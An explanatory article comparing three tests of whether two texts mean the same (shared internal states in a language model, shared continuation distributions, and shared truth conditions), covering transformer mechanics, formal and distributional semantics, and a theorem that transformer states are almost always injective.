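# How language models represent meaning: internal states, distributions of text and truth conditions

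## What does it mean to ask whether two texts mean the same to a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by drawing tokens from these probabilities one at a time. The network computes the probabilities from long lists of numbers, called its internal states, which change with the text.

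A researcher can compare two texts by the internal states they produce in a language model, or by the probabilities the model assigns to what might come next. Philosophers and linguists have long compared sentences without a model, by asking in what circumstances each would be true. Each comparison provides a test of whether two texts mean the same, but the tests may give different results. The two tests that involve a model are hard to judge without knowing what the model computes.

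### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that list. Many tokenizers use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the list reaches the size its designers want. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. The vocabulary of Muse Glimmer, an openly available model from Meta, has 200,000 base tokens and 2,048 special ones for purposes such as handling images, 202,048 in total, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The sample used to build the base tokens was 35% code, 35% multilingual text, 15% mathematics and 15% English.

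The numbers carry no information about meaning. "Hot" and "cold" could be neighbours in the list or a hundred thousand places apart without making any difference to the network. A sentence and its translation usually have few tokens in common, so any likeness between them has to arise later.

### From tokens to internal states

Most language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the computation step by step. The computation begins with the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers (a vector) for each token in the vocabulary. In Muse Glimmer each row has 6,656 numbers, and the whole table has about 1.34 billion. The model looks up the row for each token of the text. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text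 about loans.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 52 of them in Muse Glimmer. At every position in the text, each layer makes two additions:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For position *i*, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel) computes a "query" vector *qᵢ* from the vector at that position, and a "key" vector *kⱼ* from the vector at each position *j* up to and including *i*. The score of *j* for *i* is *qᵢ · kⱼ* / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, multiplies the vector at each position *j* by a learned matrix, and takes the weighted sum of the results. In "The soup is hot", attention can add information about soup to the vector for "hot".

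The feed-forward update works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix, which returns the vector to its original length.

Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector for "soup" is the same in "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold". Only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole text.

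An internal state is the vector at a given layer and token position. When no layer or position is specified, the term means the vector after the final layer at the last token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study the same vector in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* because, they argue, it alone is used to predict the next token, and earlier positions matter only through their effect on it.

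The standard picture is one vector per layer and position, but some current models depart from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a transformer that carries several vectors side by side at each position between layers. Other designs replace much of the attention with linear attention, a variant that takes less computation. It keeps a running summary of the text so far instead of going back over every earlier position. Kimi Linear, one of the models in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), has 20 linear attention layers and 7 with full attention. For models like these, anyone who claims that two texts produce the same state has to specify which numbers make up the state.

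### From the last state to the next token

To get from the state to a prediction, the model first normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale. It then multiplies the result by another large table, the unembedding matrix, which has one set of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The outcome is one score per token, so 202,048 scores in Muse Glimmer. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If token *t* has score *z*(*t*), its probability is

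P(*t*) = exp *z*(*t*) / (the sum of exp *z*(*u*) over all tokens *u*)

Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, and that after "The capital of France is" the scores were 3 for "Paris", 1 for "a" and 0 for "hot". The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

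Within one model, equal final states always give equal next-token distributions, but equal distributions don't guarantee equal states. Adding 2 to every score in the example doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from final state to probabilities as softmax applied to the unembedding matrix times the normalised state. Many models normalise by dividing the vector by its root mean square, which removes almost all information about its length, so two states that differ only in length give practically the same probabilities.

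### From the next token to all continuations

A model writes longer text by repetition. It computes the next-token distribution, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model computes a new distribution for the lengthened text. The loop runs until the program draws a special end token. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities along the way. For an input *s* and a continuation made of the tokens *t₁* to *tₙ*,

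P(*t₁ … tₙ* | *s*) = P(*t₁* | *s*) × P(*t₂* | *s t₁*) × … × P(*tₙ* | *s t₁ … tₙ₋₁*) × P(end | *s t₁ … tₙ*)

where the bar means "after". If "hot" has a probability of 0.2 after "The soup is", a full stop has 0.5 after that, and the end token then has 0.1, the model gives the continuation "hot." a probability of 0.01.

The continuation distribution of an input is the set of probabilities the model assigns to each text that could follow. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea and defines a language model as a probability distribution over complete texts, where a text's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities. However, *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that well-behaved next-token probabilities don't always define a distribution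 over finite texts. For example, if the end token can never follow once a certain symbol has appeared, some of the probability goes to texts that never stop.

There are infinitely many possible continuations of a text, so researchers can't write out the full distribution and instead estimate what they need by sampling. To estimate how often a model's continuations of "The capital of France is" mention a river, they can sample a thousand continuations and count the ones that do. The variance of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, as Re and colleagues explain, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

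In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) propose representing a text by its continuations. They found that 10 to 20 sampled continuations per text were enough to approximate how far apart two texts are. They score each continuation by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rather than by its probability, so that long continuations do not score low merely for being long.

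They also call the next token alone "a very incomplete semantic representation", because a common word such as "The" is often the most likely continuation whatever the text is about. Having the same continuation distribution is a much stronger condition than matching on the next token, because the two texts' next-token distributions must also match after every continuation with nonzero probability.

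If two texts shared only the final vector at the last input token, the architecture would guarantee the same distribution for the next token, but the distributions for later tokens could differ. When the model predicts the second new token, its attention heads draw on the vectors at all earlier positions and in all the lower layers, and the final vector at the last input token is only one product of that computation.

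### Three tests of shared meaning

People usually assume that "means the same as" is an equivalence relation, which means it is reflexive (every text means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A) and transitive (if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C). Such a relation sorts all texts into groups called equivalence classes, with each text in exactly one group.

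A simple recipe produces such relations. Take any rule that assigns one thing to each text, and count two texts as equivalent when the rule assigns them the same thing. Sorting texts by their number of letters is a trivial case. The three tests follow the recipe with more interesting rules:

- Same internal state: two texts share a meaning if one model computes the same final-layer vector at the last token of each.
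- Same continuation distribution: two texts share a meaning if one model gives every possible continuation the same probability after each.
- Same truth conditions: two texts share a meaning if they are true in exactly the same circumstances, which philosophers model as sets of possible worlds.

All three require exact sameness, whereas experiments mostly measure how close two states or two distributions are. Unlike sameness, closeness is not transitive. Suppose a researcher counts two states as alike when they are at most one unit apart, and three states lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. The first is like the second and the second is like the third, but the first is not like the third. A researcher who wants to sort states or distributions into classes by closeness therefore needs a further rule for where to draw the boundaries.

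### Five pairs of texts

Abstract tests are easier to judge on cases. The following pairs each separate things that usually go together.

- (a) "John has at least two cats" and "John has two or more cats". The wording differs, and with it the tokens, but both sentences set the same minimum number of cats.
- (b) "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche", an English sentence and its French translation. Here hardly any tokens match, and the two sentences normally appear among quite different neighbours, since English text tends to follow English and French to follow French.
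- (c) "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Hesperus is the ancient Greek name for the evening star and Phosphorus the name for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. Anyone can accept the first sentence without looking at the sky. The second took astronomy to establish.
- (d) "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold". Only one word changes, and the two words occur in much the same company (soup, weather, drinks, baths). A waiter who mixed them up would still hear about it.
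- (e) "The capital of France is" and "The city with the Louvre is". Both invite the next word "Paris", though one is about government and the other about a museum. Neither is a complete sentence, so neither is true or false as it stands, and the truth-conditional test gets no grip until someone finishes them.

### Two questions under one wording

The question of whether two texts mean the same can be about a public language, such as English or French. These languages belong to communities of speakers, and what "The soup is cold" means in English does not change when a company retrains its model. Accounts of public meaning differ considerably. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and speakers' communicative intents, which lie outside language. Liu, Trager and colleagues report this position and dispute it. The truth-conditional test is about public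 language too, because it can be stated without referring to a language model.

The question can also be about the state a text produces in one particular model and the continuations that model makes probable. The answer then depends on the model's weights, and so on its training data. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) defines the meaning of a text as the class of all inputs that lead a model to the same state, and stresses that these states are "subjective" in the sense that they vary with the model. A network with random initial weights has states and continuation distributions, and sorts texts into classes by them, even before it has processed any English.

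The answer also depends on what comes before the text. A chatbot's input normally opens with instructions from the developer that the user never sees, and these also affect the final state. A fair comparison of two texts therefore keeps the rest of the input the same.

Asking a chatbot whether two sentences mean the same differs from all three tests. The model continues a longer text that contains both sentences and the question. Liu, Trager and colleagues caution that a model may output the answer that two sentences are similar without representing them internally in the same way.

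## What makes two sentences mean the same on the truth-conditional and distributional accounts?

Logicians developed the truth-conditional account of meaning for artificial languages, and philosophers and linguists later applied it to English. The distributional account came separately from linguists who studied which words appear near each other, and the builders of language models later adopted it. Each account has trouble with a case that the other handles well.

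### From Frege to Lewis

Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician, needed an artificial language with a very clear structure to reduce arithmetic to logic. In his scheme, a name refers to an object, and a predicate refers to a function that takes an object and returns "true" or "false". Daniel Harris traces much of modern semantics to this scheme in *How the Philosophy of Language Grew Out of Analytic Philosophy*. Frege also argued that sentence meanings have parts, because people understand sentences they have never met before and so must be able to work out what a sentence means from its words and how they combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* treats this as the standard argument. Linguists call the principle that a sentence's meaning depends on its words and how they combine compositionality.

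In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for an artificial language. His definition implies, for every sentence of the language, a statement like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Tarski used the meanings of the sentences, which he took for granted, to define truth. In the 1960s the American philosopher Donald Davidson instead took truth for granted and used it to explain meaning. He proposed that a theory that implies such a statement for every English sentence could serve as a theory of meaning for English.

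Davidson wanted to explain meaning without treating meanings as objects, a constraint that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists under "No Meaning Entities". One objection to his proposal is that "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is also true, because snow is white and grass is green, but it gives the wrong meaning. Davidson answered that the theory has to give the right truth conditions for every sentence, including "This is snow" when someone points at a lawn.

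Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague and the philosopher David Lewis built theories that assign each sentence an object as its meaning. Montague saw no important theoretical difference between English and the languages of logic. Lewis distinguished what a word means from the facts about its speakers that give it that meaning, and warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics".

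### Propositions as sets of worlds

Frege's functions are too coarse to be meanings. Suppose, to use W. V. Quine's example, that every animal with a heart has a kidney and vice versa. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" are then true of the same animals, but they don't mean the same. In the 1940s, Rudolf Carnap proposed considering what a predicate is true of in each possible world, meaning each way things could have been. Some worlds contain animals with hearts but no kidneys, so the two predicates are not true of the same animals in those worlds.

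For a whole sentence, this gives a set of worlds. Write ⟦A⟧ for the set of worlds in which sentence A is true. Then:

- The proposition that A expresses is ⟦A⟧.
- A entails B if ⟦A⟧ ⊆ ⟦B⟧, that is, if every world in which A is true is also one in which B is true.
- A and B have the same truth conditions if ⟦A⟧ = ⟦B⟧, which happens exactly when each entails the other.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) illustrates the definition with four worlds, *w₀* to *w₃*, in which John has zero, one, two or three cats. "John has at least two cats" and "John has two or more cats" both express the set {*w₂*, *w₃*}, so pair (a) passes the test. "John has at least one cat" expresses {*w₁*, *w₂*, *w₃*}. This set includes {*w₂*, *w₃*}, so having at least two cats entails having at least one, but not the reverse.

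Pair (b) also passes, because the set doesn't depend on whether the sentence is in English or French. Pair (d) fails. If both sentences are about the same soup at the same moment, no world makes both true, so their sets have no members in common.

### Composing "Every cat purrs"

A compositional theory has to derive these sets from the words. In each world, "cat" can stand for the set of cats and "purrs" for the set of things that purr. "Every cat" is harder because it doesn't stand for any particular animal. Some earlier theorists proposed that a phrase like "every pig" stands for a universal pig, and Lewis asked what colour that pig would be.

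Montague's solution was to let such a phrase stand for a set of properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) explains. "Every cat" stands for all the properties that every cat has. If each property is itself a set of things, this comes to

⟦every⟧(A) = the set of all sets X such that A ⊆ X

In a world with two cats, Felix and Tom, and a dog, Rex, the sets that include every cat are {Felix, Tom} and {Felix, Tom, Rex}. If only Felix and Tom purr, the set of purring things is {Felix, Tom}, which is one of those two sets, so "Every cat purrs" is true. If only Felix purrs, the set is {Felix}, which is not one of them, so the sentence is false. Repeating this check for every world gives the sentence's proposition.

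Other quantifiers work the same way. "Some cat" stands for all the sets that contain at least one cat, as "some dogs" does in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers*. "No cat" stands for all the sets that contain no cats. Negation turns a proposition into its complement, the set of all the other worlds.

These definitions predict entailments. "No cat purrs" entails "No black cat purrs", because black cats are cats. "Some cat purrs" does not entail "Some black cat purrs". In 1980 the linguist William Ladusaw used this difference to explain where the word "ever" can occur. It is acceptable in "No cat ever purrs", where an inference from a larger set to a smaller one is valid, and odd in "Some cat ever purrs", where it isn't. Linguists have since refined his rule, but it is an example of truth conditions predicting where a word occurs.

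### Too much sameness

A necessary truth is true in every world, so all necessary truths express the same proposition. "If Rome is in Italy, then Rome is in Italy" therefore has the same truth conditions as Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove.

Pair (c) raises the same problem. Saul Kripke argued that a proper name refers to the same object in every world. If he is right, "Hesperus" (the evening star) and "Phosphorus" (the morning star) both refer to Venus in every world, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in all the same worlds as "Hesperus is Hesperus". On the truth-conditional account, learning something means ruling out worlds, so whoever discovered that Hesperus is Phosphorus learned nothing.

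Philosophers call a distinction hyperintensional if it separates sentences that are true in the same possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of "You have a 40% chance of succeeding" and "You have a 60% chance of failing". These are true in the same worlds, but people are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear the first.

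Some philosophers defend the account of propositions as sets of possible worlds without modifying it. Robert Stalnaker holds that people who doubt a necessary truth don't know which proposition the sentence expresses. This is hard to accept in the case of a mathematician who wonders whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because she knows what the words mean.

Timothy Williamson blames unreliable mental shortcuts. He points out that people accept "Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox" and reject "Vera is a female fox because she is a vixen", though "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms. If every such judgement revealed a difference in meaning, there would be hardly any synonyms. This is a good reason to distrust judgements about "because", but it does less to explain away the apparent difference in pair (c), where the second sentence reports a discovery about the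 sky.

Other philosophers change the theory, for example by treating propositions as structured, so that a proposition contains the meanings of the sentence's parts as well as its truth conditions. "Green grass is green" and "White snow is white" then differ in meaning, because only the first proposition contains the meaning of "grass". However, if a name contributes only the object it refers to, the propositions for both sentences in pair (c) have the same parts (Venus, identity and Venus again), so the sentences still mean the same on this account.

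Frege responded by giving each expression a sense, a way of presenting its referent, in addition to the referent. "Hesperus" presents Venus as the evening star and "Phosphorus" presents it as the morning star, so the sentences differ in sense. But it is hard to decide when two senses are the same. If every change of wording changes the sense, no two differently worded sentences share one. Reports of beliefs about beliefs also seem to need senses of senses, and so on without end.

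Two-dimensional semantics keeps the sets of worlds but adds a second layer of meaning. David Kaplan developed it for words like "I". When Elvis said "I am Elvis", he expressed a necessary truth, the proposition that Elvis is Elvis. But the meaning of "I" is a rule that picks out whoever is speaking, so if Aretha Franklin says the same words, she expresses a falsehood. Because of that rule, a listener who can't see the speaker learns something from the sentence.

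Some philosophers extend the treatment to names, though this is controversial. Suppose "Hesperus" follows a rule such as "the body people see in the evening", and "Phosphorus" follows a similar rule for the morning. In a world where the evening star is Mars and the morning star is Venus, people who say "Hesperus is Phosphorus" say something false, but "Hesperus is Hesperus" is true wherever anyone says it. The treatment still can't distinguish one mathematical theorem from another, because theorems are true whichever world the speaker is in.

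| What two sentences must share | Pair (a), two ways to say "at least two" | Pair (c), Hesperus and Phosphorus | Two unrelated theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of worlds | same | same | same |
| Structure built from referents | depends on how the theory analyses "or more" | same | different |
| Fregean sense | depends on how finely senses differ | different | different |
| Two-dimensional rule, extended to names | same | different | same |

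Every repair gives different meanings to some sentences that are true in the same possible worlds. None has become standard, partly because people seem to want different criteria for sameness of meaning in different cases. "It's windy and rainy" and "It's rainy and windy" intuitively mean the same, but a theory that counts the order of the parts as structure would give them different meanings.

### The company words keep

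In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the linguist Zellig Harris defined the distribution of a word as the sum of all its environments, meaning the stretches of language around it. He claimed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, "oculist" can appear in almost all the same environments as "eye-doctor", but it shares far fewer with "lawyer", which differs more from it in meaning.

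The British linguist J. R. Firth made a similar point in 1957 when he wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". He had written earlier that one of the meanings of "night" is its tendency to occur with "dark". Firth considered this one kind of meaning among several and did not propose to replace the others with it.

These claims can be read in a weak or a strong way. On the weak reading, contexts are evidence of meaning. Anyone who reads "We filled the tarvel to the brim and drank from it in turn" can tell that a tarvel is some kind of vessel. On the strong reading, contexts constitute meaning, so the meaning of "tarvel" is nothing more than where the word occurs. In a 2008 survey, the linguist Alessandro Lenci makes the distinction a little differently. His strong version is the psychological claim that meeting words in contexts shapes how people represent their meanings.

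Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, trace the dispute over whether distribution captures meaning back to Zellig Harris, who proposed using patterns of co-occurrence as data for a theory of meaning. His proposal is closer to the weak reading. Supporters of the strong reading sometimes cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that Wittgenstein's "use" included what people do while they talk, most of which a collection of texts leaves out.

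Lewis distinguishes a word's meaning from the facts that give it that meaning. The contexts in which "cat" appears could be among those facts, while the meaning itself is the set of cats in each possible world. A strong reading of the distributional account on which contexts play this role is compatible with truth conditions. It conflicts with them only if the meaning is taken to be the distribution itself.

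### Measuring the company

The simplest record of a word's distribution is a row of counts, with one number for each word that might occur near it. Raw counts are misleading, though, because "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log₂ [ P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) × P(*c*)) ]

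Suppose that, of 10,000 word pairs from a text, "cat" occurs in 100, "purr" in 50, and both in 20. By chance they would share 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5 pairs. They share 40 times as many, so their PMI is log₂(40), about 5.3 bits. A PMI of zero means that two words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance. PMI inflates the scores of rare words. Two words that each occur once, in the same pair, have a PMI of log₂(10,000), about 13.3 bits.

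"Cat" and "purr" have a high PMI but don't mean the same thing, so researchers compare whole rows to find words with similar meanings. "Cat" and "kitten" should have similar rows, since both have high values for "purr", "fur" and "milk".

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, which learns a short vector for each word by training a small neural network on a prediction task. Grindrod reports that its vectors did better than count-based ones on tests of word similarity, with fewer numbers per word. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that one version of word2vec still approximates a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, which are calculated from word counts.

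That version trains the network to tell real word pairs from false ones. For each real pair, a program makes *k* false pairs by keeping the word and drawing its partner at random, according to frequency. With *k* = 5, the 100 real pairs with "cat" lead to 500 false ones, and about 2.5 of those contain "purr". The text has 20 real pairs of "cat" and "purr", so the odds that such a pair is real are 20 to 2.5, or 8 to 1. The network expresses the logarithm of these odds as the product of two vectors, one for the word and one for its partner. In general, the best value is

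*w* · *c* = ln [ P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) × P(*c*)) ] − ln *k*

This is PMI in natural logarithms, minus a constant. For "cat" and "purr" it is ln 40 − ln 5 = ln 8, about 2.1. The result assumes that the vectors are long enough for every product to reach its best value, so the shorter vectors people use in practice only approximate it.

### Hot, cold, not and every

Pair (d) is awkward for this account. Suppose the PMI values of "hot" with "soup", "weather" and "bath" are 3, 4 and 3, and those of "cold" are 3, 5 and 2. A standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two rows, which is 1 when they point the same way. Here it is about 0.97, so the words are near-synonyms by this measure.

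The text may still contain the difference between synonyms and opposites. Dekang Lin and colleagues (2003) separated the two by searching for patterns such as "from X to Y" and "either X or Y", which suit opposites better. Their success supports the weak reading, because it shows that contexts can be good evidence of meaning even when overall similarity summarizes them poorly.

"Not", "every" and "no" are harder. They occur with words of nearly every kind, so their neighbours show little about how they change the truth conditions of the rest of the sentence. Whole sentences are also difficult, because most long ones never occur twice and so have too few contexts to count. Adding up the word vectors avoids the counting but gives "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" the same vector. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen instead look for entailment in the probabilities of whole texts.

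Exact sameness is also too strict a requirement, since no two words have identical contexts in a large collection of text. The contexts of translations, such as pair (b), are especially different. But the account correctly distinguishes the sentences in pair (c), because "Hesperus" occurs with "evening" and "Phosphorus" with "morning", so their rows differ.

### Joining the accounts

A truth-conditional theory can calculate the meaning of "every cat" from the meanings of "every" and "cat", but it usually takes the set of cats as given. Distributional methods learn from text that "cat" is closer in meaning to "kitten" than to "lorry". Gemma Boleda's 2020 survey, *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory*, lists these graded, data-driven word representations among the main strengths of distributional methods. Several researchers have tried to combine the strengths of the two approaches.

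Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark proposed a compositional theory of vectors in 2010. Nouns are vectors, as before, but a verb such as "chase" is a three-dimensional block of numbers that takes a subject and an object and returns a vector for the sentence. Entry *k* of the vector for "Dogs chase cats" is

*sₖ* = the sum of *dogᵢ* × *chaseᵢₖⱼ* × *catⱼ* over all *i* and *j*

"Cats chase dogs" normally gets a different vector from "Dogs chase cats" because subject and object enter at different places. The theory leaves open what the numbers in a sentence vector represent. If there are two numbers, one for true and one for false, "not" can swap them, but then all true sentences get the same vector, which is as coarse as Frege's result. With hundreds of numbers, sentences can be more or less alike, but it is no longer obvious how "not" should change the numbers.

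In *Functional Distributional Semantics* (2016), Guy Emerson and Ann Copestake instead represent things as vectors and words as functions. The function for "cat" takes the vector of a thing and returns the probability that "cat" is true of it. For a sentence like "The dog chased the cat", the model assumes a separate hidden vector for the dog, the cat and the chase. Training adjusts the functions to make the observed words probable.

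"Hot" and "cold" can then apply to the same kinds of thing without ever being true of the same bowl of soup. Emerson's later work treats quantifiers as conditions on probabilities, so "Every cat purrs" requires that the probability that something purrs, given that it is a cat, is 1. Two words mean the same in this framework if their functions agree on every possible thing. This standard is truth-conditional, but the functions are learned from text, and it is an empirical question whether training on text alone would make "hot" and "cold" exclude each other.

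## Do texts that produce the same internal state share a meaning?

If a language model gives two texts the same final vector, it also gives them the same next-token distribution, so one could conclude that they have the same meaning for that model. Two papers that share some authors turn this idea into a definition.

### A meaning as a class of texts

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as an equivalence class of sentences. They reason that people can only express a meaning through sentences, that several sentences can usually express the same one, and that none of these sentences has a special status. So they take the meaning to be the whole group. Two sentences in a group may share no tokens, so a group can include a sentence and its French translation, as in pair (b). The definition covers only complete sentences, so it doesn't apply to pair (e).

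A function φ does the sorting by turning each sentence into a list of numbers. In their example, two sentences are equivalent if the same entry in the list is the largest for both. In 2024 Liu and colleagues, in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, required the numbers themselves to match:

M(*x*) = { *x′* : φ(*x′*) = φ(*x*) }

The meaning of *x*, written M(*x*), is the set of all texts with the same state φ(*x*). In their formulas the state is the list of next-token scores, although they also count the inner layers' activations as part of it. The final-layer vector determines the scores, so two texts with the same final-layer vector share a meaning if the state is only the scores.

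This makes meaning relative to a model, because φ depends on the model's weights. Suppose "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are single tokens, and an engineer overwrites one token's row in the embedding matrix with the other's. The edited model computes the same state for both sentences in pair (c), so they now share a meaning for that model. The engineer could do the same to "hot" and "cold", and "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" would then share a meaning too. A shared state therefore shows that the model doesn't distinguish two texts at that point in its computation, but not that they mean the same to English speakers.

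A theorem from October 2025 implies that in a standard transformer, two different texts almost never lead to the same internal state. Liu and colleagues assume instead that many different texts lead to each state, in which case the classes of texts that share a state could be interesting.

### Why two texts almost never collide

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for almost all parameter settings of a transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, the map from token sequences to final-layer vectors at the last token is injective, meaning that no two different sequences produce the same vector. This holds with probability 1 when the initial weights are drawn at random from any distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and the model is trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

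A transformer can give different token sequences different internal states even though several of its parts discard information. Normalisation, for example, sends many vectors to the same result. But the network only has to separate a finite number of token sequences, not every possible vector, and the continuous space it places them in has plenty of room to keep them all apart.

The proof starts with two fixed texts, *s* and *t*. Let *h*(θ) be the squared distance between their final vectors when the model has weights θ. A collision is a setting of the weights for which *h*(θ) = 0.

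The first step is to show that *h* is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products and exponentials have this property, and so do the smooth activation functions in most current models. Division has it if the divisor is never zero, and normalisation layers add a small constant to ensure this. A network built from such parts is real-analytic in its weights.

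A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, if a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and *h* = (*a* − *b*)², then *h* is zero only on the line *a* = *b*, and a point chosen at random from the plane has probability zero of lying on that line. By contrast, the function max(0, *a*) is not real-analytic, and it is zero on half the plane.

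So either *s* and *t* collide for every setting of the weights, or they collide for practically none. A single setting that separates them is enough to rule out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in each of two cases:

- The texts differ in length or in their last token. Set the layers to add nothing, so that the final vector is just the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position. Then choose different values for the two texts.
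- The texts have the same length and the same last token, but differ earlier. Pair (a) is an example, if each word is one token. "John has at least two cats" and "John has two or more cats" both have six tokens and end in "cats", and they first differ at the third token ("at" and "two"). Tune one attention head so that the last position puts nearly all its weight on the third. Choose the embeddings so that "at" contributes something there and "two" contributes nothing. The final vectors then differ.

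A model with these weights wouldn't be useful, but the proof only needs the setting to exist. It follows that *s* and *t* collide with probability zero when the weights are initialized at random. There are finitely many pairs of texts below the maximum length, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

Training could still move the weights into the collision set. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. The risk is that a step might flatten a whole region of weights onto a set with no volume. If the determinant of the matrix *I* − η∇²L(θ) isn't zero at a given point, the step only stretches and bends the space around that point, without flattening it.

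The determinant is real-analytic too, so it is again enough to find one setting of the weights where it isn't zero. The proof uses all-zero weights, for which the model gives every token the same probability. Let *w* be the difference between these equal probabilities and the target probabilities in the training example, *d* the length of the state vector, and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues calculate the second derivatives and get a determinant of (1 − η²‖*w*‖²)ᵈ. This is positive when the step size is below 1, because the length of *w* is always below 1. The distribution of the weights therefore still has a density after each step, and the probability of a collision stays at zero however the training examples are grouped into batches.

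Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the vectors after every layer. For each layer, either some pair of texts gets the same vector whatever the weights, or almost all weights give every text a different vector. The extension also covers training with Adam, which is more common than plain gradient descent for language models, assuming that Adam's steps don't flatten regions of weights.

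### Looking for collisions in real models

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six language models, with additional tests on larger and compressed ones. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed collection called The Pile and Python code, and compared the final vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. No two vectors coincided at any layer. Their plots set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 10⁻⁶, and the smallest distances they found were far larger:

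| Model | After the first layer | After the middle layer | After the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth. Von Strauss found the same growth in Llama 3 and Qwen models and attributes it to the vectors getting longer. When he corrected for length, the separation stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, so the growth doesn't show that later layers separate texts better.

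In a second search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten texts with the closest vectors and extended each by one token, trying every token in the vocabulary. By their count, this compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. That is still a tiny sample of the possible pairs. Gemma 3 1B, one of the models they tested, has more than 34 billion pairs of one-token texts alone. The search therefore supports the theorem but adds little certainty to it.

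The closest pairs are more informative about meaning. In Llama and Mistral, they were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only in a few blank lines at the end. The researchers found no pairs of differently worded texts that were comparably close.

They also built texts with the same most likely next word, "dog", by adding "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each. The smallest distance between any two final vectors was 3.5 in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama, so the final vector still depends on the passage even when the passage doesn't change the most likely next word.

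A model's internal states retain enough information to recover a text's exact wording. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a program called SipIt that takes the vectors at all positions of a text and works from left to right. At each position, it tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. It recovered every token of 100 texts from GPT-2 Small's vectors, taking 28 seconds per text on average. Recovering a text from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method to future work.

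### Exceptions

Anyone who edits the weights can make different texts produce the same internal state. For example, they can copy one token's embedding over another's, or give two positions the same position vector and adjust the other weights so that nothing else encodes the order of the tokens. Random initial weights followed by ordinary training produce such collisions with probability zero.

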